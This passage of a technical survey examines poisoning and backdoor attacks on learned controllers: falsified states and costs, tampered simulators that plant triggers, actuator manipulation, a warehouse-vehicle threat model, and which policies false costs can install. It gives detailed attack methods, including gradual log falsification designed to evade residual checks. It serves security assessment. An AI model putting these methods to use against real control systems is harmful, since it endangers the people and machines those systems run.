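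Digge and colleagues proved the same for any controllable linear system whose full state the designer can measure. The proof assumes noise-free data, and their simulations with noisy data support the result. The attacker doesn't need to know the dynamics or the design method, only that the designer wants a stable controller. The simplest version of the attack changes a reading where it appears as a next state but not where it appears again as the current state of the following record. A second version removes this inconsistency by generating a whole false trajectory. The changes are still large, though, and an engineer who knows roughly how the machine moves would notice a cart that triples its distance from the origin without any force.

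### Reported incidents

*Deep reinforcement learning control approach to mitigating actuator attacks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) lists three reported attacks on control systems: the attack on the Maroochy water services, the Stuxnet malware, and the attack that caused the Ukraine blackout. None of them targeted a learned controller. Teixeira and colleagues describe one of Stuxnet's modes of operation as a replay attack.

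The evidence on learned controllers comes from research rather than documented cases of someone poisoning a controller in service. Digge and colleagues tested their attacks in simulation, as did Tsuboi and colleagues. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) carried theirs over to a real robot in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*. A poisoned controller can look like a badly trained one, so an operator might not recognise an incident.

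### Can an attacker change only the cost?

Many controllers compute the cost themselves from the measured state and the applied action. An attacker therefore cannot change the reward alone, although the theory of reward poisoning assumes this is possible. If an attacker replaces the cost of 1.1 in the vehicle's sample record with 0, a designer who has the cost formula can recompute the correct value from the recorded position, velocity and force. To change the recomputed cost, the attacker would have to falsify the state or the action, which also distorts what the learner infers about the machine's motion.

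Huang and Zhu require their attacker's false costs to fit a single quadratic formula in the recorded states and actions, which makes them harder to notice. This works against a learner that estimates the formula from the data, but not against a designer who wrote the formula. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*, King, Do and Chen (2023) avoid this problem by falsifying the recorded states of a learner that already has its cost formula.

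Huang and Zhu also name cases in which the cost does come from outside the learner. A recommendation system learns from clicks and purchases, a dialogue system from users' sentiment or engagement, and a robot that works with people from their dissatisfaction. In networked control, the plant may send the cost to a distant controller, and an attacker can falsify or jam the signal on the way.

Only the robot and the networked plant are physical control loops, and the network case covers fewer systems than it appears to, because a remote controller that receives the states could compute most costs itself. The exception is a cost that depends on something only the plant can measure, such as the quality of a finished product. An assessor can settle this for a given controller by finding out where each term of its cost comes from.

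### Tampered simulators

Computing the reward locally doesn't protect a learner that trains in a tampered simulator. The robotics simulators MuJoCo and PyBullet receive an action and return the next state, and the user's own code computes the reward. Rathbun and colleagues planted a backdoor through the simulator without reading or changing any reward.

At random moments during training, a simulator controlled by the attacker adds a trigger, a fixed pattern, to the observed state. If the policy responds with the action the attacker wants, training continues as if the trigger had never appeared. Otherwise, the simulator ignores the policy's commands and executes random actions, usually for several steps. Random actions do badly in nearly every task, so the user's own reward code penalises the policy for ignoring the trigger, and the policy learns to respond as the attacker wants. An exact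 match is impractical in a continuous action space, so the attack accepts any action within a set distance of the target. The trigger made a policy trained this way accelerate a real wheeled robot and crash it at a crossing.

Simulator developers and cloud computing providers can do this. Other recent backdoor attacks edit the learner's stored experience, which often requires malware with access to the training machine's memory.

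### Sensors, actuators and stored records

An attacker on the sensor network of a control loop has less freedom than tabular models suggest, because the sequence of readings has to look like the motion of a machine. Tabular models only require a false state to be one of the listed states. The attacker that Tsuboi and colleagues consider must also falsify each reading as it arrives, without seeing later ones, and can't alter the commands, because the designer chose them in advance.

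Their solution is to apply the same transformation to every reading, chosen so that the false data fit some linear model exactly as well as the true data fit the true one. For example, their theorem allows an attacker to reverse the sign of every reading. The motion then looks as regular as before, but every command seems to push in the opposite direction, so the designer builds a controller that pushes the wrong way. The theorem assumes that the designer has no prior knowledge of how commands affect the state, since anyone who knew which way the motor turns would catch the reversed sign.

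Wu and colleagues model actuator commands sent over an open, shared network, where an attacker can add an error to each command. Poisoning a learner this way depends on the log recording the action the learner chose, as in Liu and Lai's model, rather than the action the machine executed. If the machine measures and logs the force it applied, the log is accurate and no longer hides the change. Searching a continuous range for a harmful command also requires read access, because the black-box attacker in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* must observe states, actions and rewards while trying replacements.

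The tabular assumption fits best when the attacker targets stored data, because someone with write access to a control log can do what Ma and colleagues' attacker does. Designers can narrow this access. In Shinohara and colleagues' model, the commands and some of the sensor records are in protected storage, for example behind encryption and authentication, while the attacker can change the remaining sensor records without limit. Digge and colleagues also leave the commands unchanged, but their reason is that the designer chose them and might notice a change.

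Tabular settings usually involve either a complete batch or learning that the attacker follows step by step, and the fine-tuning buffer fits neither. Hu and colleagues' attack falsifies next states in this buffer. They list three ways an attacker could gain access to it: a compromised logging path, a service that aggregates the data, and an insider with write access. They consider the buffer easier to reach than the original training process or the finished model's parameters.

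| Access point | Who could reach it | What tabular studies assume | Does the assumption carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost signal | People who give feedback; someone on the network between plant and controller | The attacker can set each reward separately | Fails if the controller computes the cost itself; carries over with changes if the cost comes from outside, because the learner fits one function to all the costs |
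| Sensor readings | Someone on the sensor network or with physical access to a sensor | The attacker can replace a state with any other on the list | With changes: the readings must form a plausible trajectory |
| Actuator commands | Someone on the network between controller and actuator | The list of actions is finite, and the learner logs the action it chose | With changes: the attacker must search a continuous range; fails if the machine logs the applied action |
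| Stored dataset | An insider or intruder with write access; contributors to a shared dataset | The attacker can read everything and edit it before training | Unchanged |
| Simulator | Its developer; a cloud computing provider | The attacker can change both rewards and transitions | With changes: the attacker controls transitions but often not rewards |
| Fine-tuning buffer | Someone with access to the logging path or aggregation service; an insider | The attacker faces a complete batch or follows all of the learning live | Fails: the attacker reaches only recent records, and the learner starts from an existing model |

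The last column rates the assumption behind each attack, not how dangerous the attack is. Hu and colleagues' attack on the buffer depends on its own assumptions, and access to a stored dataset doesn't guarantee that an attacker can install any policy in continuous spaces, as it does in the tabular setting.

### What an assessor should write down

Ma and colleagues describe their attacker by knowledge, permitted changes and goals. For a control loop, an assessor should write down the attacker's access, knowledge, limit on changes and aim, and what would count as detection.

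An attacker's access depends on when they can change the data as well as where. Tsuboi and colleagues assume the attacker acts during data collection, while Digge and colleagues allow changes at any point until the designer uses the data. Shinohara and colleagues assume that measurements are clean once the controller is running, so their results don't cover an attacker who continues to alter measurements after that.

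The attacker's knowledge varies just as much. Tsuboi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the dynamics, the design method and the detection rule, as an intruder might after a long time inside the company's network. Digge and colleagues assume one who has only the data. Shinohara and colleagues call their own all-knowing attacker unrealistic, but use it to analyse the worst case.

The attacker's aim affects which access points matter. Huang and Zhu's attacker wants a stable controller that steers the vehicle to a dangerous place. By their analysis, false costs alone can't make a linear-quadratic learner adopt an unstable policy, because no cost they allow makes such a policy optimal. False dynamics can, as the example with x′ = −2x showed. An assessor worried about instability should therefore look first at sensors and stored states.

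The limit on changes and the test for detection need separate entries, because an assessor can tell little about detection from the size limit alone. Researchers have often measured stealth by the size of the change, but Tsuboi and colleagues object that the designer has no clean copy to compare with. On a standard benchmark, they compared their attack with an older one that altered the data by a similar amount. Both made the controlled system unstable, with the state growing in the long run by a factor of about 2.7 per step under their attack and 1.2 under the older one. The designer's anomaly score, which adds up the squared residuals under the best-fitting model, stayed practically at zero under their attack and rose to about 22,000 under the older one.

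Shinohara and colleagues proved that no detection test can be certain if it uses only the dataset and part of that dataset is unprotected. The same column of readings could be the unaltered output of one sensor, or the output of a sensor that reads twice as high, halved by an attacker. To tell the cases apart, the designer needs outside information, such as a long stretch of data known to be clean. The entry for detection should state what that information is.

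### A warehouse vehicle

A hypothetical warehouse vehicle logs ten records a second, 16 hours a day, five days a week, and sends them to a server. Every Sunday the server fine-tunes two models on the week's logs, much as Hu and colleagues describe. One predicts how the vehicle moves, and the other predicts where workers will press a complaint button. The vehicle uses both models to plan its driving. It adds the predicted complaints to a penalty that its own software computes from position error and motor force.

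A week produces 2.88 million records. The table fills in the five entries for two possible attackers.

| Entry | Contractor with write access to the log server | Worker on the warehouse floor |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can read and edit every stored record until training starts on Sunday | Can press the button, but can't see the logs |
| Knowledge | The data format, last week's models and the training code | Roughly where and when the vehicle drives |
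| Limit on changes | 1% of the records: 28,800, or 48 minutes of driving | Ten false complaints a day |
| Aim | The vehicle brakes too late at one loading bay | The vehicle avoids one aisle |
| Detection | The server's records differ from a copy on the vehicle, or their residuals exceed the usual range | One worker or one aisle accounts for far more complaints than the others |

The contractor gains nothing by falsifying the position-error part of the cost, because the software recomputes it. Falsifying next states is more promising. If the records near the loading bay show the vehicle slowing down faster than it did, the planner will start braking too late there. The worker needs no computer access. The tabular assumption that an attacker can change the cost alone holds for the complaint term.

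Checking residuals against last week's model is unreliable if the contractor had already falsified last week's records. By making a small change every week, the contractor could move the model a long way without being detected, much as a slowly growing sensor error can avoid the alarm in a running loop. Comparing against a fixed model from before the contractor arrived would expose the accumulated change, but it would also pick up real wear on the brakes.

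Cancelling the contractor's password wouldn't repair the vehicle, because last Sunday's model would stay in use and next Sunday's training would start from it. The operator would have to go back to a model from before the contractor had access and retrain it on the vehicle's own copies of the logs.

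## Stating the attacker's target when actions are continuous

The contractor in the warehouse example wants the vehicle to brake too late at one loading bay. An assessor who tests for this must decide how late the vehicle has to brake for the attack to count as a success, because no learner will reproduce a chosen braking force exactly. Tabular studies don't need this threshold because the learner either takes the target action or doesn't.

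### Why an exact target fails

The tabular attack by Ma and colleagues requires the target action's Q-value to exceed that of every other action by a fixed margin ε. No positive ε works if the Q-function is continuous in the action, because actions close enough to the target have Q-values within ε of the target's. For example, if the Q-value falls off as the square of the distance from a target force of −1, a force of −1.0001 has a Q-value only 0.00000001 lower. Larger false rewards may make the Q-value fall off faster, but they don't help the attacker, because some force closer to the target will still be within the margin.

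Other tabular definitions of success have the same problem. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) requires the target policy's long-run reward to exceed every other policy's by ε. The paper assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state, so in a finite task, changing the action in a single state can affect the total. In a continuous state space, a policy can act completely differently from the target in a tiny region and still earn almost the same reward. The condition therefore fails for such policies as well as for those whose actions are close to the target's.

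When the learner is still training, Liu and Lai, like Rakhsha and colleagues, count the steps at which its action differs from the target action. With continuous actions, a learner that is always off by a millionth would mismatch at every step, so a nearly perfect attack would count as a complete failure.

### Sets of acceptable actions

The usual repair is to accept any action within a radius r of the target action:

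target action set in state s = { a : distance(a, π†(s)) ≤ r }

If the target is a set of actions, the attacker needs the best action in the set to have a higher Q-value than every action outside it. A positive margin is then possible, provided that the Q-function peaks inside the set and not on its edge. Requiring every action in the set to meet this condition would rule out a positive margin, since an action just inside the edge has almost the same Q-value as one just outside. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use the same kind of condition to extend their test for linear MDPs to target sets.

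Researchers measure the distance from the target action in different ways. Rathbun and colleagues count a success when every component of the action is within 0.2 of the target, and *Fox in the Henhouse* also limits the largest error in any component. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors, allows a Euclidean distance of up to 0.05. For a robot with six motors, the set of actions that Rathbun and colleagues count as successes has about 50,000 times the volume of the set that *UNIDOOR* allows. A success rate therefore means little unless the radius and the distance measure are reported with it.

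*SEBA* (2025), which attacks the observations of a finished policy, sets the target as an interval for one action component and leaves the others free. This suits an attacker who wants hard braking and doesn't care about the steering. An interval target is also much easier to hit than a small ball. If each component runs from −1 to 1, an interval of length 0.4 covers a fifth of all actions, regardless of the number of components. A ball of radius 0.0625 covers 6% of the action space in one dimension, 0.3% in two, and about one six-millionth in five.

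### Curvature as a substitute for a margin

An attacker can also keep a single target action and ask only that the learner come close to it. This works if the Q-function that the learner ends up with curves downwards from its peak a\* at some minimum rate c:

Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a) ≥ (c/2) · |a − a\*|²

A learner whose action is within d of the best value then satisfies

|a − a\*| ≤ √(2d/c)

If the curvature is 2 and the loss is at most 0.01, the action is within 0.1 of the best one. An attacker who has put the peak at the target action can therefore tolerate a slightly imperfect learner.

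The same inequality gives a margin for a target set. Every action more than r from the peak has a value at least cr²/2 below the maximum, so a target ball of radius 0.1 around the peak has a margin of 0.01 when the curvature c is 2. Halving the radius cuts the margin to a quarter, so the learner must estimate values four times as accurately to keep its chosen action inside the ball.

Problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs have this curvature. In the first example, the vehicle's cost includes a tenth of the squared force. This term alone gives a curvature of 0.2, and future costs can only add to it. A force with a loss of at most 0.01 is therefore within 0.32 of the best one. The learner in Ma and colleagues' work also requires the estimated weight on the action to stay above a small positive number, so false costs can't reduce the curvature to zero. The best action is therefore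 unique even without a margin, and Ma and colleagues can state the target as a gain and an offset.

A neural network gives no such guarantee. Its Q-function may have two peaks far apart with almost the same height, and a learner that loses only 0.01 could be at the wrong peak. Steep sides around the target peak don't rule this out, because the inequality has to hold for all actions.

### Replacing actions when the worst one is known

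In *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024) built an attack around a target action set. Their attacker sees each state, action and reward and, like Liu and Lai's, can replace the chosen action before the machine executes it. Training runs for K episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1. The attacker tries to minimise both the number of steps at which it replaces an action and the number at which the learner chooses an action outside the target set.

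In the white-box version, the attacker knows the environment and applies Liu and Lai's strategy for discrete actions to the target set. The attacker leaves any action in the set unchanged and replaces any other action with the worst one available in that state.

Luo and colleagues prove that the best policy within the target set then looks optimal to the learner. They work backwards from the last step of an episode, where every action outside the set produces the worst possible result and the best action inside it therefore looks best overall. This gives the learner reason to stay in the set at the last step. The same argument then applies to the step before, and so on back to the start.

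This attack makes the value drop abruptly at the edge of the set, from that of an accepted action to that of the worst one. The continuity argument against a margin no longer applies, and in theory the attacker could make a single exact action look best. But a learner that tries actions at random from a continuous range would practically never hit that action, so the target is a set large enough for the learner to find.

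When the set of target actions is small, Luo and colleagues let the attacker wait through some early episodes. Until the attack begins, actions near the set have values similar to those inside it, and these values can guide the learner toward the set. Once the attack creates a sharp drop in value at the set's edge, all actions outside it look equally bad to the learner.

The learner may not settle on the target action. The attacker leaves the rewards for all accepted actions unchanged, so the learner picks the one with the highest true reward. With a target of −1, a radius of 0.1 and a true best action of −0.5, it would move towards −0.9. The attacker must therefore choose a radius small enough that even the accepted action best for the victim does the intended harm.

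The number of replaced actions has a bound of the same form as Liu and Lai's for discrete actions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

replaced actions ≤ [R + 2H² · √(R · ln(1/δ))] / Δ

where R is the learner's regret and Δ is the smallest gap, over all states and steps, between the value of the best policy in the set and that of the worst action. Each replacement costs the learner at least Δ in the task as it appears to the learner, and a learner with low regret can't afford many such losses. The square-root term allows for bad luck.

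Luo and colleagues infer that Δ is positive because the gap is positive in every state. As with Liu and Lai's bound, this doesn't follow when there are infinitely many states. The inference does hold if, for example, the gap varies continuously over a closed and bounded set of states.

### Searching for a bad action

LCBT (for "lower confidence bound tree"), the black-box attack mentioned earlier, searches regions of the action space for a bad action. *Action-Manipulation Attack and Defense to X-Armed Bandits* (2022) used a similar tree before LCBT, against learners that choose from a continuous range but have no changing state.

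The attacker keeps one tree for each step of the episode. Each tree's root represents the whole action space, and each split divides a region in two. For actions between −1 and 1, the first split might produce the regions −1 to 0 and 0 to 1. Each region has one representative action. The attacker also groups the states into M regions so that it can apply experience from one state to similar states.

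When the learner chooses an unwanted action, the attacker starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the branch with the lower value bound. At the end of the path, it executes the action that represents the region. The bound for a region is the average total reward observed after using its action, minus three allowances:

- one for chance, which shrinks with the square root of the number of trials
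- one for differences between states in the same group
- one for differences between actions in the same region

A region with few trials has a low bound, so the attacker tries it in case it contains a worse action. Once the allowance for chance is no larger than the allowance for the region's size, the attacker would learn little from more trials of the same action, so it splits the region. The tree's regions are therefore smallest around the worst actions.

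The attacker uses an average to estimate an action's value assuming the learner stays in the target set afterwards. If the learner leaves the set later in the episode, the attacker counts the action's immediate reward but treats all later rewards as zero. The average is therefore too low early in training, when the learner still leaves the set often, but the proof treats it as unbiased.

With probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, the theorem gives

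replaced actions ≤ 2[D + 2H² · √(D · ln(1/δ₂))] / (Δ − 2σ) + 18 · M · H² · N · ln(2MHK²/δ₁) / (Δ − 2σ)²

Here σ limits how much a Q-value can vary within one group of states, and N is the total number of regions in all the trees. The groups must be small enough to keep σ below half of Δ. D is the *dynamic regret*, which compares the learner in each episode with the best policy for that episode. It is needed instead of ordinary regret because the attacker's replacements change as the search improves, so the learner's task keeps changing. The second term is the loss due to the search.

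At the scale of the experiments, this bound is too loose to predict actual numbers. The simplest experiment has episodes of 10 steps, 16 groups of states and 300,000 total steps. Even if Δ were 1, the largest value that the reward range allows, and each tree kept its initial three regions, the second term would exceed 25 million at δ₁ = 0.05, far more than the number of steps. The theorem does show that if the dynamic regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the share of replaced actions shrinks towards zero.

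### Agreement in one, two and five dimensions

Luo and colleagues ran both attacks on three small tasks. In the first, a slider on a rod earns reward for moving far and incurs a penalty for falling off. The target policy keeps the slider within the middle 70% of the rod. In the second, a vehicle on a square earns more reward the closer it is to the centre, and the target policy keeps the vehicle outside a circle of radius 1. The third task is a five-dimensional version of the second.

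The experiments tested the attack on three deep reinforcement learning algorithms. DDPG trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their Q-values. TD3 is a more stable successor to DDPG, and PPO keeps each change to its policy small. The table gives the share of the trained policy's actions that fell in the target set. The two figures in each cell are for 300,000 and 400,000 training steps in the one-dimensional case, and for 700,000 and 800,000 in the other cases.

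| Task | Radius | Learner | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 0.0625 | DDPG | 99.8%, 99.9% | 99.1%, 99.1% |
| One dimension | 0.0625 | PPO | 98.6%, 98.6% | 98.6%, 99.5% |
| Two dimensions | 0.31 | DDPG | 83.6%, 77.5% | 72.7%, 70.7% |
| Two dimensions | 0.31 | TD3 | 99.6%, 99.9% | 99.1%, 98.6% |
| Five dimensions | 0.497 | DDPG | 82.5%, 88.1% | 52.8%, 64.6% |
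| Five dimensions | 0.497 | TD3 | 95.9%, 98.3% | 97.0%, 97.4% |

The attacker needed more replacements against DDPG than against TD3 in two dimensions. Luo and colleagues attribute this to TD3 coping better with a changing environment. That can't be the whole reason for DDPG's lower agreement. Agreement is also lower under the white-box attack, where the attacker's rule is fixed and the learner's task doesn't change. DDPG may have trouble fitting a smooth network to the sharp drop at the edge of the target set, or it may be less reliable on these tasks.

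The vehicle can behave differently from what the attacker intended even when agreement is high. In the two-dimensional task, an action that is 0.31 off can carry the vehicle 0.31 into the circle that the target policy avoids. Reward increases towards the centre, so the learner can gain reward by using that tolerance. The rewards converged to those of the target policy, which suggests that the trained vehicles didn't stray far, but an assessor should also count how often the vehicle enters the circle.

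Another limitation of the test is that, for the one- and two-dimensional tasks, it measured agreement in states that the target policy had visited. A poisoned learner that misses the target may end up in other states, where its agreement could be lower. Misses also add up over an episode. If they were independent, a learner with 71% agreement would stay in the target set for all ten steps in 3% of episodes, compared with 90% for a learner with 99% agreement.

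### How dimension raises the attacker's cost

The number of tree regions in the bound grows as K^E, where K is the number of episodes and the exponent is

E = log 2 / log(2/ρ²)

The number ρ says how much one split shrinks a region's size. If each split halves one of m action coordinates in turn, it takes m splits to halve the region in every direction, so ρ = 2^(−1/m). This matches the settings in all three experiments. Substituting it gives 2/ρ² = 2^((m+2)/m), and therefore

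E = m/(m + 2)

To tell actions apart at a resolution w, the attacker needs about 1/w^m regions and about 1/w² trials in each, or about 1/w^(m+2) trials in total. With K trials, the attacker can therefore use about K^(m/(m+2)) regions.

The exponent is always below 1, so the cost of the search per episode eventually falls towards zero. It shrinks as K^(−2/(m+2)), apart from logarithmic factors, which is very slow in high dimensions. The table shows how many times longer training must run to cut this cost to a tenth, and how thinly the attacker's experience was spread in each experiment.

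| | One dimension | Two dimensions | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent E | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/7 |
| Increase in episodes to cut the search cost per episode to a tenth | 32 times | 100 times | 3,162 times |
| Groups of states | 16 | 81 | 59,049 |
| Average visits to each group at a given step of the episode | 1,875 | 1,235 | 1.7 |
| Share of the action range in a target set that lies fully within it | 6.3% | 7.5% | 0.5% |

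The number of state groups grows even faster than the number of action regions. Nine cells per coordinate give 81 groups in two dimensions and 59,049 in five, and the bound is proportional to the number of groups. If the gap Δ halves, the attacker needs cells half as wide to keep σ small enough, which multiplies the number of groups by 32 in five dimensions. The squared denominator contributes another factor of 4, so the search term becomes 128 times as large.

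Luo and colleagues write that dividing the action space with a binary tree may cause a "slight performance loss" in high dimensions. Their bound grows much more steeply than "slight" suggests, but it is only an upper bound. In five dimensions, the attacker saw each group of states less than twice on average at a given step, yet still brought TD3 to 97% agreement.

A likely reason is that any action clearly worse than the accepted ones will steer the learner into the target set, so the replacement doesn't have to be the worst action. Such replacements were easy to find in these experiments because each target policy was the best one under a single restriction and still earned a good reward. A target policy that performs badly leaves fewer actions that are worse, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it takes the attacker more effort. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about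 how much effort an attacker would need to teach a robot with many motors to do something harmful.

### Targets that a learner rarely hits

Since 2024, work on altered actions in continuous spaces has largely shifted to backdoors. A common method raises the reward when the learner takes the target action while the trigger is present. In a continuous space, the learner may almost never take that action, so the attacker has almost no chances to raise the reward.

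Ma, Zhou and colleagues solve this by also changing the action in some of the learner's stored records to the target action, plus a small random error. Without this step, the backdoor's success rate fell from 89% to 42% on simulated robots and from 53% to 10% on tasks with several learners. Leaving it out made almost no difference (86% and 84%) on a set of simpler tasks, several of them with discrete actions. *Angel or Demon* (2026) also notes that changing the action as well as the state and reward can strengthen a backdoor when target actions are sparse.

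The attacker in Luo and colleagues' paper changes the actions the machine executes, while the attacker in Ma, Zhou and colleagues' paper rewrites the record afterwards. A separate log of the executed actions would therefore distinguish the two attacks.

Luo and colleagues expect a larger target radius to help the attack because the learner would hit the target set more often. But when Ma, Zhou and colleagues increased their radius within a small range, success didn't rise consistently. They suggest that a looser target makes the link between the trigger and the action less clear.

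Rathbun and colleagues' tampered simulator instead makes the random actions that follow a missed target last longer the further the chosen action is from it, so the learner can improve gradually without ever having hit the target. In their simulated robot experiments, an error of 1 in the action's worst component led to eight random steps, and an error of 0.25 led to two. With the tolerance of 0.2, the attack succeeded 92% to 98% of the time on three simulated robots. Two reward-poisoning backdoors that Rathbun and colleagues adapted from discrete actions succeeded at most 66% and 8% of the time, even though their false rewards also depended on distance from the target.

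An attacker who alters stored data doesn't have to wait for the learner to try an action. *CS-GBA* (2026) replaces selected actions in datasets from simulated walking robots with harmful ones labeled with high rewards. It measures success by how far the robot's total reward falls when the trigger appears, which requires no target action or radius. That measure is enough for an attacker who only wants the robot to fail, but it wouldn't show whether the contractor's vehicle had learned to brake late at the chosen loading bay.

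## Working out feasibility and cost for linear systems with quadratic costs

When the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the attacker's target is a gain K and an offset k, and known formulas connect both to the costs. An assessor can use these formulas to work out which policies false costs can produce and how much the costs must be falsified to produce each one.

### From costs to a policy

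Huang and Zhu write the cost of one step as

cost = xᵀDx + dᵀx + uᵀEu + constant

The weights D, E and d correspond to ½Q, R and q in the first vehicle example. The term xᵀDx must never be negative, and uᵀEu must be positive for every nonzero action u.

Under the best policy, the expected total cost from state x is also quadratic: xᵀPx + hᵀx + constant. Four formulas, solved in order, give the policy:

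1. P = D + γAᵀPA − γ²AᵀPB(E + γBᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA
2. K = −γ(E + γBᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA
3. h = d + γ(A + BK)ᵀh
4. k = −(γ/2)(E + γBᵀPB)⁻¹Bᵀh

The first is the *Riccati equation*. It sets the cost from now on equal to the cost of the current step plus the discounted cost from the next state onwards. P appears on both sides, so a solver usually starts with a guess for P and repeatedly substitutes the result back into the equation.

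Only D and E enter the first two formulas. An attacker who changes only d therefore shifts the offset without changing the gain.

A simple example is the system x′ = 1.2x + u, which has one state and one action, with D = E = 1 and no discounting. Without control, the state grows by 20% per step. The Riccati equation becomes P = D + 1.44·E·P/(E + P). Starting from zero, repeated substitution gives 1, 1.72, 1.91 and 1.95, converging to P = 1.952. The gain is −1.2P/(E + P), or about −0.79. Under this controller x′ = 0.41x, so a deviation shrinks to less than a tenth of its original size in three steps.

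Ma and colleagues use the same formulas, except that their formula for the gain omits a factor of 2. The factor is needed because their cost has a ½ on the state term but not on the action term. The gains of −1.32 and −2.39 given earlier for their vehicle are therefore optimal for a force penalty half as large as the stated one. The attack still works because the attacker and learner use the same formula.

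### The attacker's problem

Given a target gain K† and offset k†, the attacker looks for the costs closest to the true ones that make this policy optimal. In Huang and Zhu's version, the unknowns are the false weights D, E and d, together with P and h, and they must satisfy

1. P = D + γAᵀPA − K†ᵀ(E + γBᵀPB)K†
2. (E + γBᵀPB)K† = −γBᵀPA
3. h = d + γ(A + BK†)ᵀh
4. 2(E + γBᵀPB)k† = −γBᵀh

along with the sign conditions on D, E and P. These are the four formulas for the policy, rearranged. The Riccati equation is not linear in P when K is unknown. Here the attacker has already fixed K† and k†, so every equation is linear in the unknowns. The sign conditions also define a convex set, so the whole problem is convex, and a standard solver either finds the smallest falsification or reports that no costs will do.

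If one set of costs produces the target policy, so do infinitely many others. Multiplying D, E and d by the same positive number doesn't change the policy, and *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) lists other changes that leave the gain the same. The attacker can therefore pick the set with the lowest attack cost. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (Zhang and Ringh, 2023) shows that recovering the costs from a controller's behaviour is in general ill-posed, meaning that the behaviour doesn't determine a unique answer. An auditor who has only the poisoned controller therefore can't generally reconstruct the false costs behind it.

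The learner estimates D, E and d by least squares from a column of numbers, and Ma and colleagues let the attacker enter any numbers in that column. The learner's fit must satisfy the sign conditions, so it is itself an optimisation problem, nested inside the attacker's. They replaced this nested problem with a stricter one, in which the fit must satisfy the sign conditions even when the learner doesn't impose them. The stricter problem is convex, but it may miss an attack that changes the numbers less.

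Huang and Zhu do not need a substitute problem because their false costs must follow a single quadratic formula exactly. But when the attacker measures the Euclidean size of the change, the two approaches give the same answer for data like theirs. The clean costs in both experiments already follow a quadratic formula exactly. Any part of the falsification that no such formula can express does not affect an unconstrained fit and only makes the change larger, so the smallest successful attack leaves it out.

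The approaches do differ for an attacker who minimises the sum of the absolute changes. Ma and colleagues found such an attack on their vehicle that altered only 10 of 400 rewards, by a total of 5.44 against an original total of 2,088.57, and moved the vehicle's stopping point as effectively as their other attack. But the ten false rewards don't fit the formula that the other 390 follow, which has only 18 unknown coefficients. A designer who fitted the formula using a method that a few outliers couldn't distort would find the false rewards.

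### Which gains false costs can produce

In a table, false rewards can install any policy. For the one-state system, by contrast, each gain requires one particular ratio of state weight to action weight:

D/E = −K · (1 − 1.2(1.2 + K)) / (1.2 + K)

This follows from solving the gain formula for P and substituting the result into the Riccati equation. If the ratio is negative, no positive costs produce the gain.

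| Gain K | Resulting motion | Ratio D/E required |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | x′ = −0.3x | −6.8 (impossible) |
| −1.1 | x′ = 0.1x | 9.7 |
| −0.79 | x′ = 0.41x | 1 |
| −0.6 | x′ = 0.6x | 0.28 |
| −0.4 | x′ = 0.8x | 0.02 |
| −0.3 | x′ = 0.9x | −0.03 (impossible) |

Every gain between −2.2 and −0.2 stabilises the system, but positive costs can produce only those between −1.2 and about −0.367, which is 42% of the range.

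Gains outside this range are wasteful under any positive costs. With K = −1.5, the state overshoots zero. A gain of −0.9 gives x′ = 0.3x, which produces the same squared state at every step as K = −1.5 with only 36% of the squared force, so no learner with a positive cost on force would choose −1.5. A gain of −0.3 pushes so weakly that the state shrinks slowly and the controller has to keep pushing. Starting from x = 1, it uses a total squared force of 0.47, whereas K = −0.367 uses 0.44 and also keeps the state smaller.

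The limit of −0.367 corresponds to a state weight of zero. Zanon and Bemporad work through this limit for x′ = 2x + u. When the cost function penalizes only force, applying no force gives the lowest cost, but the state grows without bound. Among the controllers that bring the state back to zero, the one with the lowest cost changes the growth factor from 2 to ½. For the system here, it changes the factor from 1.2 to 1/1.2, or 0.833.

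An attacker who wants K = −0.4 must cut the ratio of state weight to action weight from 1 to 0.02. The smallest total change to the two weights that achieves this is to leave the action weight at 1 and cut the state weight by 98%. The poisoned controller still stabilises the system, but it takes 11 steps to reduce a deviation to less than a tenth of its initial size.

In his 1964 paper "When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?", the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which controllers are optimal for some cost. His question led to the field of *inverse optimal control*, which tries to recover the cost function from observed behaviour and known dynamics, as *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) explains. Research continues, for example in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025).

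Kalman solved the case of a single action in continuous time with a condition on how the control loop responds to different frequencies. Huang and Zhu adapted a later version for discrete time and several actions, and added the discount factor and the offset. Their test assumes that the attacker can steer every part of the state, that A is invertible and that no action is redundant. For the one-state system, the test's two main conditions reduce to 0 < 1.2 + K ≤ 1/1.2. The gain of −1.5 violates the lower bound, and −0.3 violates the upper bound. The offset needs no test because, for any gain that passes, the attacker can produce any offset by choosing d.

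An assessor can also use a solver to search for suitable weights instead of checking frequencies. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) uses this version of the test for a different purpose, fitting a controller to demonstrations. It accepts only gains that are optimal for some D and E, because such gains have the stability and robustness of an optimal controller.

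These impossibility results depend on the form of the cost. Neither Huang and Zhu nor Ma and colleagues allow terms that multiply the state by the action. Zanon and Bemporad proved that if the cost may include such terms, every stabilising gain is optimal for some positive cost. For K = −1.5, one such cost is

2.03x² + 1.8xu + 0.5u²

The cost is positive unless x and u are both zero. The simpler cost (u + 1.5x)² shows why this works, because it penalises any action other than −1.5x.

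A batch learner that fits only D, E and d can't represent the product term, so the attacker can't lead it to K = −1.5. The online learner in Huang and Zhu's paper fits a Q-function that contains products of state and action, so an attacker who sent it the cost above would lead it to that policy. Their claim that some policies are unreachable "no matter how the attacker falsifies the cost parameters" therefore applies to their batch learner, but applies to their online learner only if the attacker uses costs without product terms.

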